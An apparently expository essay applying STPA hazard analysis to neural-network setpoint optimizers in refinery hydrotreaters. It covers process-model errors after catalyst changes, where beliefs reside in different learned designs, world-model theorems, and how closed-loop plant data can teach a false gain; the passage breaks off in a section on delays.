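# Wrong and outdated process models in learned plant optimizers as a causal factor in STPA

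## What does STPA mean by a controller's process model?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm, preferably while they can still change the design. Older methods, such as fault tree analysis, look for components that break and trace how the failure spreads. STPA covers broken components too, but it assumes that accidents also happen when every part does what its designers intended and the parts interact badly.

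Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example in the *STPA Handbook*. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, the movement triggered the very sensitive sensors on them. The landing software interpreted the signal as touchdown and shut off the descent engines about 40 meters above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, stresses that no component failed. The sensors detected a real vibration, the signal got through, and the software did what its specification required after a touchdown signal, but it had wrongly registered that the spacecraft had landed.

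Analysts would call that record part of the software's *process model*, which is the controller's internal beliefs about the thing it controls. The idea applies fairly easily to a thermostat or a pilot. It is harder to apply to a neural network that engineers have trained on years of a refinery's records and that now sets temperature targets for a chemical reactor. The network's beliefs about the reactor can be wrong and lead to a dangerous command, but nobody has written them down.

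### Four steps and a loop

In the first step of an STPA analysis, the analysts identify losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as deaths, damaged equipment, pollution or a failed mission. From these they derive hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. A release of toxic material from a plant is a hazard even if the wind carries it away from the town. In the second step they draw a diagram of the control structure, with commands going down the page and feedback going up. In the third step they go through every command and ask in what circumstances it would lead to a hazard. In the fourth step they ask why a controller would give such a command, and why a good command might not take effect.

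STPA models a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands, which the Handbook calls "control actions", to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. Actuators such as valves carry out the commands, and sensors supply the feedback. Leveson and Thomas place two parts inside the controller: a control algorithm, which selects the command, and a process model, which the algorithm uses to select it. A thermostat's process model may be little more than the last temperature reading, perhaps with the outdoor temperature and some information about how the room normally warms and cools. Its algorithm compares the reading with the desired range and calls for warm or cool air.

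"Belief" is a technical term here and does not imply that the controller has a mind. The thermostat's belief is a stored number, and a human operator's is what psychologists call a mental model. Both occupy the same box in the diagram, and the analysis treats them alike.

Thomas takes the requirement for a model from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's four conditions for control: the controller needs a goal, some way to affect the system, some way to find out what state the system is in, and a model of the system. Thomas describes the last condition as a model of the system's state "and how it can change". How the state can change matters a great deal for a chemical reactor.

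### Unsafe control actions

An *unsafe control action* (UCA) is a command, or the lack of one, that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types: the controller fails to give a command needed for safety, gives one that causes a hazard, gives a potentially safe one too early, too late or out of order, or applies a continuous command for too long or stops it too soon. A command that specifies an amount, such as a braking force or a temperature, can also be unsafe because it is too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

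The running example is the automatic brake on an airliner. One entry in the table describes the autobrake providing the brake command during a normal takeoff. The entry specifies the controller, the type of error, the command and the context, and the analysts attach a reference to the hazard that follows. The context matters most because a brake command is not dangerous in itself. If it were always dangerous, designers would not have included it in the aircraft.

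Leveson and Thomas warn that beginners often put the controller's false belief in the context, as in "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing". The context has to state the true condition of the aircraft. A false belief is one possible cause of the unsafe command, so it belongs in the fourth step of STPA.

A UCA should state the true condition of the plant and leave out the controller's false belief, because braking on takeoff is dangerous whatever caused it. Including the belief would leave out cases where a circuit fails, the algorithm is badly written or another controller sends a bad instruction. Analysts also turn each UCA into a requirement by inverting it, and engineers can test "The autobrake must not brake during a normal takeoff" on a runway. A rule against braking when mistaken would be useless, because the autobrake cannot detect its own mistakes. For a neural network,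 leaving out the belief also lets analysts write the UCA without first having to agree on what the network believes.

A UCA also stays on the list when the design includes a safeguard against it. The flight crew can brake by hand, but that backup would not justify designing the autobrake to misbehave. Leveson and Thomas keep the missing brake command in the table because STPA analysts assume the worst case, in which the safeguard does not work or does not suit the situation.

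### How a process model comes to be false

The fourth step produces *causal scenarios*, which the Handbook calls loss scenarios. Each one explains how several factors together bring about a UCA. A list of factors such as "sensor failure" and "delay" is not enough, because it doesn't show how they combine. Thomas (2025) has since proposed a more formal procedure for this step in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*.

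When the trouble lies in the controller, Leveson and Thomas look for a physical failure, an inadequate control algorithm, an unsafe instruction from another controller, or an inadequate process model. They then trace a flawed process model to four causes:

- The controller receives incorrect feedback, for instance from a faulty sensor.
- The feedback is correct, but the controller misinterprets or ignores it. It may be busy or switched off, or its process model may have no place to record the condition.
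- The feedback arrives late or never, which is especially awkward if the controller fills the gap with a default value.
- The necessary feedback does not exist, because no one designed it in.

The brake example shows how an analyst uses the list. The analyst starts from a UCA in which the autobrake is armed but does not provide the brake command while the aircraft is rolling down the runway after landing. The analyst then asks what process model would make withholding the command correct. One answer is a model in which the aircraft has already stopped. The next question is how the autobrake could have acquired that model while the aircraft was still moving. The anti-skid function pulses the brakes when the wheels skid, and the wheel speed signal may briefly reach zero during the pulses. The process model then changes to "stopped", and the algorithm withholds the brakes, as it should for a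 stationary aircraft. The hazard is that the moving aircraft slows too little.

The speed sensor can work correctly throughout. A wheel can stop turning while the aircraft slides on, and the error comes from inferring aircraft speed from wheel speed. The Handbook classifies this scenario as correct feedback that the controller misinterprets. A page later, it also gives zero speed from locked wheels as an example of a sensor whose reports are correct but misleading. Both descriptions are fair, so the four causes work better as prompts for an analyst than as a classification that assigns each event exactly one cause.

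The same command may also be missing because the controller believes the aircraft is still in the air. Leveson and Thomas trace that belief to a touchdown indication that never came, then list possible reasons for its absence. The wheels may be hydroplaning on a wet runway and turning too slowly to register. Filtering may delay the speed signal, a crosswind landing may produce conflicting signs of whether the aircraft is in the air or on the ground, or a switch may have failed. Leveson and Thomas insist on this last step because a designer can't tell what to fix from "flawed process model" alone.

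### Beliefs about state and beliefs about dynamics

Both false beliefs in the brake example concern the aircraft's condition at that moment, but the Handbook tells analysts to consider a wider range of beliefs. These include a controller's beliefs about present and previous states and modes, capabilities, dynamic behavior, earlier actions, and future states (predictions), as well as beliefs about other controllers, sensors, actuators and the environment. For a process plant, the most useful sentence in the chapter may be the footnote to "dynamic behavior", where Leveson and Thomas write that the proportional, integral and derivative terms of a PID controller represent beliefs about the dynamics of the controlled process.

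A PID controller is the workhorse of industrial control. It takes the error, meaning the gap between a measurement and its target, or *setpoint*, and computes

command = P × (present error) + I × (error accumulated over time) + D × (rate at which the error is changing).

An engineer picks the numbers P, I and D to suit a particular process, such as a furnace or a tank. They are right only while the process responds as it did during tuning, although nothing in the formula describes that process.

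Simple arithmetic brings this out. Suppose a loop uses only the integral term and makes one correction each time the temperature has settled. During tuning, opening a fuel valve by 1% raised the temperature by 2 °C. Engineers call this ratio the *gain*. The loop now finds the temperature 10 °C too low and opens the valve by 5%. If the gain is still 2, the error disappears. If something in the equipment has changed and the gain has become 4, the temperature climbs 20 °C and ends up 10 °C too high. The loop takes the 5% back, and the temperature drops to 10 °C too low again. In general,

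new error = old error × (1 − true gain ÷ assumed gain).

When the true gain is twice the assumed one, the temperature swings back and forth indefinitely. When it is more than twice, each swing is larger than the last.

The error in that example was a wrong assumption about what moving the valve would do, and that assumption existed only in a tuning number. The thermometer gave accurate, prompt readings throughout, and the controller read them correctly.

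A process model therefore has two parts. The *state belief* covers the plant's current condition, and the *dynamics belief* covers how the plant will respond to a command. A prediction depends on both, so an error in either can make it wrong. Leveson and Thomas do not make this division, but it follows from their footnote and from Thomas's wording of the model condition.

It also shows that the Handbook's four causes of a flawed process model, which all concern feedback, fit false beliefs about state well but fit a wrong gain poorly. The closest match is feedback that does not exist, because no instrument in a plant measures gain and it has to be inferred from the effects of earlier moves. An appendix on scenario writing is narrower still, describing the model of the controlled process only as the state the controller believes the process is in. The chapter's lists do include gradual change,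 but under the control algorithm, which may become "inadequate over time due to changes or degradation". An analyst who checked only the four causes and found every sensor healthy could therefore miss a false belief about dynamics.

### The example plant

Control in a large process plant comes in layers. The bottom layer is the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's basic control computers. Its many loops, most of them PID, hold individual temperatures, flows and pressures at their setpoints. Many plants run a supervisory optimizer above the DCS. It reads many measurements and writes new setpoints to the DCS loops to make operation as profitable as possible within set limits. In STPA's terms, the setpoint is the optimizer's command, and the controlled process includes both the DCS loops and the equipment beneath them. Operators supervise both layers and can switch the optimizer off.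 A safety system outside these layers, with its own sensors and shutdown valves, forces the plant into a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. On a hydrotreater, that typically means cutting off heat. The first step in the emergency response published by AFPM, the American refiners' trade association, is to remove heat from the reactors, which includes tripping the furnace.

A hydrotreater removes sulfur from a petroleum fraction by passing it, mixed with hydrogen, over a catalyst. Digital Refining's *Effect of reactor inlet temperature in a hydrotreater* describes a typical unit for naphtha, a light fraction. Hot material leaving the reactors first warms the incoming feed and hydrogen in heat exchangers. A fired heater then brings the mixture up to reaction temperature before it flows through two reactors in series. In a fixed-bed reactor, the kind assumed from here on, the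 oil and gas move through a stationary packed bed of solid catalyst particles.

The reaction is exothermic, so the mixture leaves a bed hotter than it entered. A higher inlet temperature speeds up the reaction and removes more sulfur, but it also releases more heat, which speeds up the reaction further down the bed. If the bed produces heat faster than the flow can carry it away, the temperature runs away. The inlet temperature setpoint is therefore worth optimizing but dangerous to get wrong. In the example plant, a learned optimizer chooses this setpoint using a neural network trained on the plant's own history, and a DCS loop adjusts the fuel to the heater to match.

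The catalyst loses activity as it ages, and the refinery compensates by running the unit hotter. The refining trade magazine PTQ reports in its *Q4 2025 Issue* (2025) that the required temperature has risen by more than 1 °C a month in some commercial units. At 1 °C a month, a unit would finish a two-year run 24 °C hotter than it began. The refinery shuts the unit down to load new catalyst every two to five years, according to Dyke's *Hydroprocessing catalyst reload and restart best practices*.

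The restarted reactor has the same walls, thermometers and valves, but it responds differently. In *Question 20A*, a 2019 answer from the catalyst supplier Shell Catalysts & Technologies, Miller explains that fresh catalyst is highly active because little carbon has built up on its surface. The upper beds, which were poisoned and less active by the end of the previous run, may now release significantly more heat, and operators may have to change the flow of cooling gas between the beds drastically. Miller advises them to approach the intended conditions in small steps over the first month, and to keep cracked stocks (feeds from other refinery units that release a lot of heat when treated) away from the new catalyst for the first three days. Operators can face commercial pressure to move faster, since valuable feeds pile up in tanks during a long outage and the refinery's managers want them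 processed.

Miller also notes that many of the limits depend on the peak temperature in a bed rather than the average. Oil and gas rarely spread evenly across a reactor, so one part of the bed can run hotter than the rest. An optimizer that works from average readings may have an accurate state belief about the average temperature but none about the hottest spot.

In the Handbook's form, one unsafe control action for this plant is that the optimizer provides an inlet temperature setpoint above the safe limit for fresh catalyst while the reactor contains fresh catalyst. The context is what the reactor actually contains, whereas the optimizer's belief that the catalyst is old would be a cause. That false belief about the plant's state could lead the optimizer to issue the setpoint. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case, in which devices return from maintenance and assume the process is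 as they left it. A false belief about the plant's dynamics could produce the same setpoint even when every thermometer in the reactor reads correctly, if the optimizer still expects an extra degree at the inlet to have the same effect as it had on the old catalyst.

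## Where is the process model in an optimizer trained on plant history?

If an analyst suspects that the hydrotreater's optimizer has a wrong process model of the catalyst, where to look in the software depends on how the engineers built the optimizer. Some optimizers contain a separate model of the plant, which a search program uses to choose each command. Others use such a model during training, to simulate the plant for the network that will give the commands. Engineers can also train a network to give commands without building a model of the plant.

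Most public detail about commercial systems comes from the companies that sell them. The descriptions below of oPRO.ai's and Imubit's neural optimizers for refineries come from the vendors themselves, except for one trade magazine article that gives much the same account of Imubit's system.

### A model that the optimizer searches

Linares and Spinner, in *Deep Learning Optimization to Improve Refinery Operations*, describe how their company, oPRO.ai, builds an optimizer. Its engineers and the refinery's staff first sort the plant's measurements into three groups. *Manipulated variables* are those the optimizer may set, such as a temperature setpoint. *Controlled variables* are those it must improve or keep within bounds, such as the impurity of a product. *Disturbance variables* are those it observes but cannot set, such as the temperature of the incoming feed.

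The engineers then collect six months to a year of one-minute records from the plant's data historian, the database that stores its measurements. The DCS typically keeps about three months, which Linares and Spinner consider too little. A year of one-minute records is about 525,000 rows. After dealing with stretches where an instrument froze, saturated or stopped reporting, the engineers train a neural network to predict the controlled variables over the period the optimizer plans for.

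For processes with long delays they use an LSTM (long short-term memory), which is a type of recurrent network. A recurrent network reads its inputs one time step at a time and carries a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, from each step to the next:

new hidden state = u(old hidden state, new inputs)

prediction = o(new hidden state)

Training sets the weights inside the functions u and o. Between retrainings, the weights stay fixed and only the hidden state changes as measurements arrive.

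In operation, the software reads the latest measurements and searches for better setpoints with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm generates candidate sets of setpoints, runs them through the network, scores the predicted results and builds new candidates from the best ones. The score combines the economic objective with penalties for breaking limits. Engineers also set the largest step the optimizer may take at once.

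One of these optimizers runs a series of four distillation columns that separate natural gas liquids. It has 10 manipulated, 25 controlled and 10 disturbance variables, and it repeats its search every minute. Linares and Spinner report that one such application has run in closed loop, sending its setpoints directly to the plant's controls, for over two years.

Another of their examples is closer to the hydrotreater. In a complex of three naphtha desulfurization units, the optimizer determines how much feed each unit receives by adjusting two temperatures in the upstream column. It chooses new targets every five minutes, but laboratory results for sulfur and octane arrive between twice a day and once a week. The engineers fill the gaps with *soft sensors*, statistical models that estimate a slow measurement from fast ones. Part of the optimizer's information about the plant's current state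 therefore comes from other learned models, which can be wrong independently of the main network.

The parts of the process model are fairly easy to locate in this design. The state belief consists of the recent measurements, the soft sensors' estimates and the LSTM's hidden state. The dynamics belief is in the weights, but engineers also shape it by hand. Linares and Spinner assemble the overall model from smaller ones, partly to remove relationships that appear in the data but make no physical sense. If the engineers leave out a real connection, the dynamics belief cannot include it.

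No single weight in the network stores the gain, though. To find how much the model predicts an outlet temperature will change for each degree at the inlet, someone has to run the network with and without the extra degree and compare the predictions, as engineers do in simulated step tests. The result can also vary with the plant's condition. In a simulated exothermic reactor, Linares and Spinner show that the gain from feed to byproduct concentration varies more than tenfold across operating conditions.

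A wrong state estimate can therefore produce a wrong gain even if the weights are right. For example, if the hidden state wrongly implies that the catalyst has lost activity, the network will predict too small a response.

### A model used for practice

Imubit's design has a simulator and a policy. Tan (2026), writing for the company in *AI optimisation in closed-loop control*, calls the simulator a "dynamic process model". Imubit trains this network on years of plant history. It takes one to two hours of continuous measurements as context and predicts forward from there.

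The *policy* is a network that maps observations directly to commands. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial, error and reward. The policy outputs a setpoint, the simulator predicts the plant's response, and a formula turns that response into a reward, such as the product margin. The training program then adjusts the policy's weights to make commands that led to higher rewards more likely. Tan says the trained agents then run the plant in closed loop and issue new setpoints every few minutes.

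PTQ (2025) describes the same order of work for Imubit's installation at the Big West refinery in Utah. The engineers first build soft sensors from operating data and laboratory samples, and then a neural simulator that "serves as the training environment for the controller". The article reports more than 90 refining applications.

A trained policy can compute a setpoint from its inputs in a single pass, without using the simulator or predicting anything. It is unclear from Tan's account whether Imubit removes the simulator after training, because the account also describes the process models as "embedded" in the controllers. If the simulator keeps running, operators can at least see its predictions. Otherwise, the policy relies on assumptions about the catalyst that nobody can inspect or update separately.

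Suppose engineers discover after a catalyst change that the simulator's gain is too low, and they correct it. The policy's outdated process model will still determine the heater's setpoints until they retrain the policy in the corrected simulator. Tan describes Imubit's process models as continuously learning, but updating those models makes the reactor safer only if the company also retrains the policy.

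### Commands without a model of the plant

Engineers can leave out the simulator and learn from recorded decisions. In Q-learning, a common method, the network estimates a value for each command in each situation. The value is the total future reward to expect if the controller gives that command now and chooses well afterwards. Training goes through recorded transitions, each made up of a situation, a command, the reward that followed and the next situation, and moves the estimate a little each time:

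new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount × best value in the next situation − old value)

The discount is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Neither oPRO.ai nor Imubit describes its product this way, and a refinery is unlikely to train a network from scratch on a live reactor. But a plant's history already contains such transitions, so anyone with a data historian can use the method.

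Another common arrangement trains a policy, called the *actor*, alongside a *critic* that estimates the expected reward. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) assume this arrangement in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, their STPA of a neural autopilot that flies an uncrewed aircraft in formation with a crewed one. They note that in traditional control the process model "might be some form of estimation", while the control algorithm is the controller design. An analyst of a traditional controller can therefore inspect the two as separate pieces of software. A network that turns readings straight into commands has no such division, so analysts can disagree over whether a flaw lies in the model or the algorithm.

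A value estimate also combines the plant's behavior with economics. The value of an extra degree at the inlet depends on how the reactor responds, what the product sells for and how heavily the reward formula penalizes a hot bed. New catalyst or a drop in the price of naphtha can change the estimate, and an engineer can't tell from the estimate alone which of them did.

The table locates each kind of belief in the three designs.

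| | Learned model searched at each cycle | Policy trained in a simulator | Policy or value network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State belief** | Recent measurements, soft sensor estimates, LSTM hidden state | The policy's input window and any recurrent memory; the simulator has its own window | Input window and any recurrent memory |
| **Dynamics belief** | Weights of the model, separate from the search program | Weights of the simulator during training; afterwards mixed into the policy's weights | Mixed with rewards in the weights |
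| **Predictions** | Controlled variables, for each candidate in every cycle | Controlled variables during training; in operation only if the simulator still runs | A value network predicts future reward; a policy predicts nothing |
| **Assumed valid range** | Scaling constants, training data, limits and maximum step in the search | The simulator's training data, the situations the policy practiced in, limits on its output | Scaling constants, the commands in the records, limits on the output |
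| **To correct a wrong gain** | Retrain the model | Correct the simulator, then retrain the policy | Retrain the network |

A scaling constant can be part of an optimizer's process model. Engineers usually rescale a network's inputs, for example so that the lowest temperature in the training records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose the records cover inlet temperatures from 300 to 340 °C, and the refinery restarts the reactor on fresh catalyst at 290 °C. The scaled input is (290 − 300) ÷ 40 = −0.25, a value that never occurred in training. Some software clips such values to the nearest end of the range. The network would then receive 0, which stands for 300 °C, and its process model would contain a false state belief even though the thermometer was right.

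This could easily happen, because one load of catalyst lasts for years and six to twelve months of records may not include a restart.

### One command, several possible beliefs

During operation, only the design that searches a learned model has a component that an analyst could simply label "process model". It is less clear whether a policy on its own contains anything to label.

Suppose a policy raises the inlet setpoint by 5 °C. Its process model may put the outlet at 10 °C below its limit and predict that each degree at the inlet adds 2 °C at the outlet. But the policy would give the same command if the model put the outlet at 5 °C below the limit and predicted that each degree adds 1 °C. The policy may also have learned to copy what operators did on similar days, in which case it need not contain either model.

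If the policy takes the outlet limit as an input, an operator can learn more by raising the limit by 4 °C. Under the first pair of beliefs, the outlet then has 14 °C to spare, so the policy should raise the inlet by 7 °C. Under the second, the outlet has 9 °C to spare, so the policy should raise the inlet by 9 °C. Comparing commands under different goals can therefore reveal the gain, which a single command cannot determine.

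### Must a good controller contain a model?

Ashby, from whom Thomas takes the condition that a controller needs a model, also tried to prove that it does. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, describe a regulator by the probability that it takes each action in each state of the system. The state and the action together determine an outcome. Regulation is successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy:

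H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each outcome and the sum runs over all of them. A system that always ends up the same way has an entropy of zero.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. The designer could lower the entropy by shifting some probability toward whichever outcome is more common overall. For example, a 60–40 split between two outcomes has an entropy of 0.97 bits, while an even split has 1 bit. The regulator was therefore not optimal. So in any given state, all the actions that an optimal regulator takes must lead to the same outcome. The designer can keep one of them and drop the rest without changing the entropy, which leaves a rule that assigns one action to each state. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because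 its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping".

The Good Regulator Theorem uses "model" in a much weaker sense than its title suggests. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says that the title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the regulator's rule could assign the same action to every state, and they do not accept a deterministic rule as meaningful evidence of a model. A list that pairs states with actions doesn't predict anything, so an analyst can't find a belief about the plant's dynamics in it. The theorem also measures success by low entropy, which is odd for a refinery because a reactor that overheats every time has an entropy of zero and would count as perfectly regulated.

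Conant and Ashby acknowledge that a needlessly complicated optimal regulator may not be a model, even in their sense of the word. They also assume that the system's statistics stay constant, and note that if these change slowly, the best regulator needs a model that changes with them. A reactor's statistics change in this way as its catalyst ages.

The *internal model principle* is better established, but it concerns a model of outside signals rather than of the plant. *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (Francis and Wonham, 1975) studies linear controllers that must remain stable and keep regulating their outputs when the system's parameters shift slightly. It proves that such a controller needs feedback from the regulated output and an internal model of the dynamics behind the targets it must follow and the disturbances it must reject.

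Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, restates the principle using ordinary sets and functions and gives the integral term of a PID controller as a familiar example. The simplest outside signal is a setpoint that steps to a new value and stays there. An integrator holds its output steady when the error is zero, so it can generate a constant signal by itself, and in that sense it models the setpoint.

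The integrator in the earlier integral-only loop does not model the furnace. Suppose the loop assumes a gain of 2 but the true gain is 3. An error of 10 °C then becomes −5 °C, then 2.5 °C, and eventually disappears, so the loop reaches its setpoint exactly despite the wrong gain. Good long-run control is therefore weak evidence that a controller's assumptions about the dynamics are correct, and the 5 °C overshoot could be dangerous in a reactor.

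The principle applies to the DCS loop that holds the inlet at its setpoint. It has little bearing on the optimizer that chooses the setpoint, because the optimizer optimizes profit within limits and has no fixed target to return to.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove something closer to what an analyst wants. They use "world model" to mean a dynamics belief, an estimate of how likely each next state is, given the current state and an action. People use the term more broadly, for anything from predictive dynamics models to video generators, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026).

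Their agent receives a goal along with the current state. A goal can be a sequence, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between sequences, and its *depth* n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is a maximum failure rate.

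The proof extracts the model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose an observer wants to know the probability p that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain result. The observer sets a goal that the agent can satisfy in two ways. It can aim to try the action n times and get the result at most k times, or to try it n times and get the result more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of these. A competent agent tends to commit to the likelier one, so the value of k at which its choice switches is close to n × p. If it switches at about 30 out of 100 tries, p is about 0.3. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers the whole model, with an error of at most

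√(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 51, this allows an error of about 0.11 when p is 0.5. When p is 0.001, the allowed error is about 0.007, more than six times p, so the agent could qualify as competent and still treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues note more generally that agents need not learn rare transitions. In a hydrotreater, the transitions that matter most to safety, such as a temperature runaway, are rare.

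They also prove that an agent with only one-step goals needs no such model, since nobody could recover the probabilities even from an optimal agent of that kind. They tested the extraction on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models had low average errors, which shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals.

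The theorem recovers the true dynamics because it assumes an agent that succeeds in the true environment. A hazard analyst is more interested in an agent whose beliefs are false. Richens and colleagues mention a variant for this case. If the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, right or wrong, the same procedure recovers that model. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model.

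### Would a plant optimizer qualify?

A hydrotreater breaks several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires a stationary environment, one whose probabilities do not change over time, but catalyst ages. Every state has to be reachable from every other, but no setpoint turns old catalyst into fresh catalyst. The agent also has to observe the complete state, but no instrument in the reactor measures catalyst activity, and the temperature sensors may miss the hottest spot in the bed.

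Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops the assumption of complete observation and also allows agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. The environment must still be stationary, with every state reachable from every other. Cifuentes notes that the extended result depends on how the goals are phrased. It holds when goals refer to the true state, such as keeping the hottest spot below a limit, even if the agent cannot see that spot. But when goals refer only to observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. A plant optimizer's limits normally refer to instrument readings, so it could meet all of them without any belief about a hot spot between two thermometers.

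The range of goals is another weak point, because a typical optimizer has one economic objective, along with limits and prices that the staff can change. Linares and Spinner describe screens where authorized users edit the prices and switch parts of the objective on and off. These settings give an observer some goals to vary, as in the example of the outlet limit, but far fewer than the theorem needs. A policy that only picks the most profitable steady state to move to next may resemble the one-step agents that need no model.

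*World Models in Pieces* (2026) studies agents that are not competent across all the goals they could reach. For such an agent, a second model of the environment, different from the true one, can explain the same behavior, so observing the policy is not enough to identify the dynamics. The paper finds tighter guarantees for individual transitions where the agent is nearly optimal, typically the ones its decisions depend on most. For a hydrotreater policy, an analyst might be able to recover its model of ordinary moves near the usual operating point, but very little of its model of a restart.

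A catalyst change raises a further difficulty. Richens and colleagues argue, using an earlier theorem, that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. In particular, adapting requires knowing which variables cause which. A policy could handle every price and limit the refinery gave it, and so contain a good model of the old reactor, but still be unprepared for the new catalyst.

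None of these theorems guarantees or rules out that a narrow plant policy contains a recoverable model of the reactor. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that whenever an agent succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as new inputs arrive. The observer supplies this interpretation from outside, and the beliefs may be trivial.

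That is close to what STPA analysts already do when they ask what process model would make a command correct. They can ask this about any policy, as they can about a thermostat. But several sets of beliefs may fit the same commands, and the network may contain nothing corresponding to the set the analysts chose. They can check a suspected belief in a searched model by looking at the model's predictions, but with a policy they may have only its behavior as evidence.

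### What recurrent networks remember

The direct evidence is better for state beliefs, at least in small test problems. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained five types of recurrent network by Q-learning in settings where the agent could not see the whole state. They knew the rules of each setting, so they could compute or approximate the correct belief, meaning the probability of each possible state given everything observed so far. They estimated how much information about this belief each network's hidden state contained.

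In one setting, the agent learned at the start of a corridor whether a treasure lay up or down at the far end, and it had to remember this along the way. With a corridor length of 50, there are 102 combinations of position and treasure location, so complete knowledge is log₂ 102, or about 6.7 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. In another setting, the agent climbed a mountain guided only by noisy altitude readings, in some versions without knowing which way it faced. Across the main tests, the correlation between information and reward ranged from 0.53 to 0.82.

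The networks were not explicitly trained to track the state, but they learned to do so because it helped them earn reward. When Lambrechts and colleagues added randomly drifting variables that were irrelevant to the task, the hidden state lost information about them during training. A plant optimizer's memory is therefore likely to keep information about whatever affected profit and penalties in the training data. If the catalyst behaved much the same throughout the records, tracking its activity would have added little to the network's reward.

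The results do not apply directly to refineries. The LSTM, which oPRO.ai uses, was among the weakest networks in several of the tests. But oPRO.ai trains its LSTM to predict measurements, which may require it to retain more information than estimating rewards would. Finding information in the hidden state also doesn't prove that the network uses it.

Lambrechts and colleagues also tested the memory when the agent moved more randomly than usual. The information in the memory declined as the randomness increased, although they judged that it generalized reasonably well. The test changed the agent's behavior but not the rules of the environment, whereas new catalyst changes those rules.

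An earlier experiment comes closer to that situation. Lambrechts and colleagues report that Mikulik and colleagues (2020) studied recurrent networks that faced a randomly drawn environment in each episode, and found that the hidden state closely matched the summary of past observations that an optimal policy would keep. A recurrent optimizer with records from many catalyst loads might likewise learn to estimate a new catalyst's activity from the first hours of measurements after a restart. One year of records from a single load would give it no examples to learn this from.

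## How can training on plant history teach the optimizer something false?

An optimizer needs to know what will happen if it changes a setpoint, but plant history mostly shows what happened while controllers and operators were changing setpoints in response to something else. Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality Over Quantity*, give an example from the chemical engineer MacGregor. In a distillation column, returning more condensed liquid to the top (the reflux) makes the product purer. But in the records of a column under automatic control, high reflux goes with low purity, because the controller and the operators both raise the reflux when purity drops. Anyone who ignored the chemistry would conclude from these records that raising the reflux makes the product less pure.

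The hydrotreater's records can mislead in the same way. When a feed releases more heat than usual, the outlet warms up and the operators lower the inlet temperature. The records then pair hot outlets with cool inlets, and a network may learn that cooling the inlet heats the outlet. Statisticians call this *confounding*. A third factor, here the feed, moves both variables, so the correlation between them differs from the effect of one on the other.

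### The simplest case

Let u be the inlet's deviation from its normal temperature, y the outlet's deviation, and d a disturbance such as a reactive feed. The plant and its existing controller follow two equations:

y = K·u + d

u = −c·y + r

K is the true gain, c is how strongly the controller pushes back, and r is test movement that someone adds for reasons unrelated to d. Solving the equations together gives

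y = (K·r + d) ÷ (1 + K·c)

u = (r − c·d) ÷ (1 + K·c).

The disturbance appears in both. If an engineer now fits a straight line that predicts y from u, the slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of u:

learned gain = (K·var(r) − c·var(d)) ÷ (var(r) + c²·var(d)).

With K = 2, c = 0.5 and var(d) = 1, the result depends on how much test movement the records contain.

| Variance of the test movement | Learned gain (true gain: 2) |
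|---|---|
| 0 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 9.75 | 1.9 |

Without test movement, a disturbance of 1 °C leaves the outlet 0.5 °C above normal and the inlet 0.25 °C below. Every disturbance produces the same ratio, so the slope is −2, which is −1 ÷ c. K has dropped out entirely, and the regression has recovered the controller's own rule, inverted. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give the same result for systems that change over time. Enqvist, in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, gives the general formula, with a spectrum in place of each variance. (His slide has a minus sign in the denominator, but the input spectrum he derives calls for a plus.)

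The false line also fits every record exactly, including any that the engineer held back for testing. Collecting more records would not help, because the formula depends on the variances and not on the number of records.

The error appears only when the optimizer takes over. For example, to cool the outlet by 1 °C, an optimizer with a learned gain of −2 raises the inlet temperature by 0.5 °C, and the outlet gets 1 °C hotter. The correlation in the records held only while the old controller was setting the inlet temperature. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, distinguishes two errors, the bias that a network picks up from closed-loop data and the shift in the data once the network starts to act.

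### Delays and noise models

The example is static, meaning the outlet responds to the inlet instantly. A delay can remove the error. Suppose the outlet responds a minute later, and each minute's disturbance is unrelated to the one before. The inlet move at 10:00 reacts to the disturbance at 10:00 but affects the outlet at 10:01, when there is a new disturbance. An engineer who regresses the outlet on the previous minute's inlet will find the true gain of 2, even without test movement.

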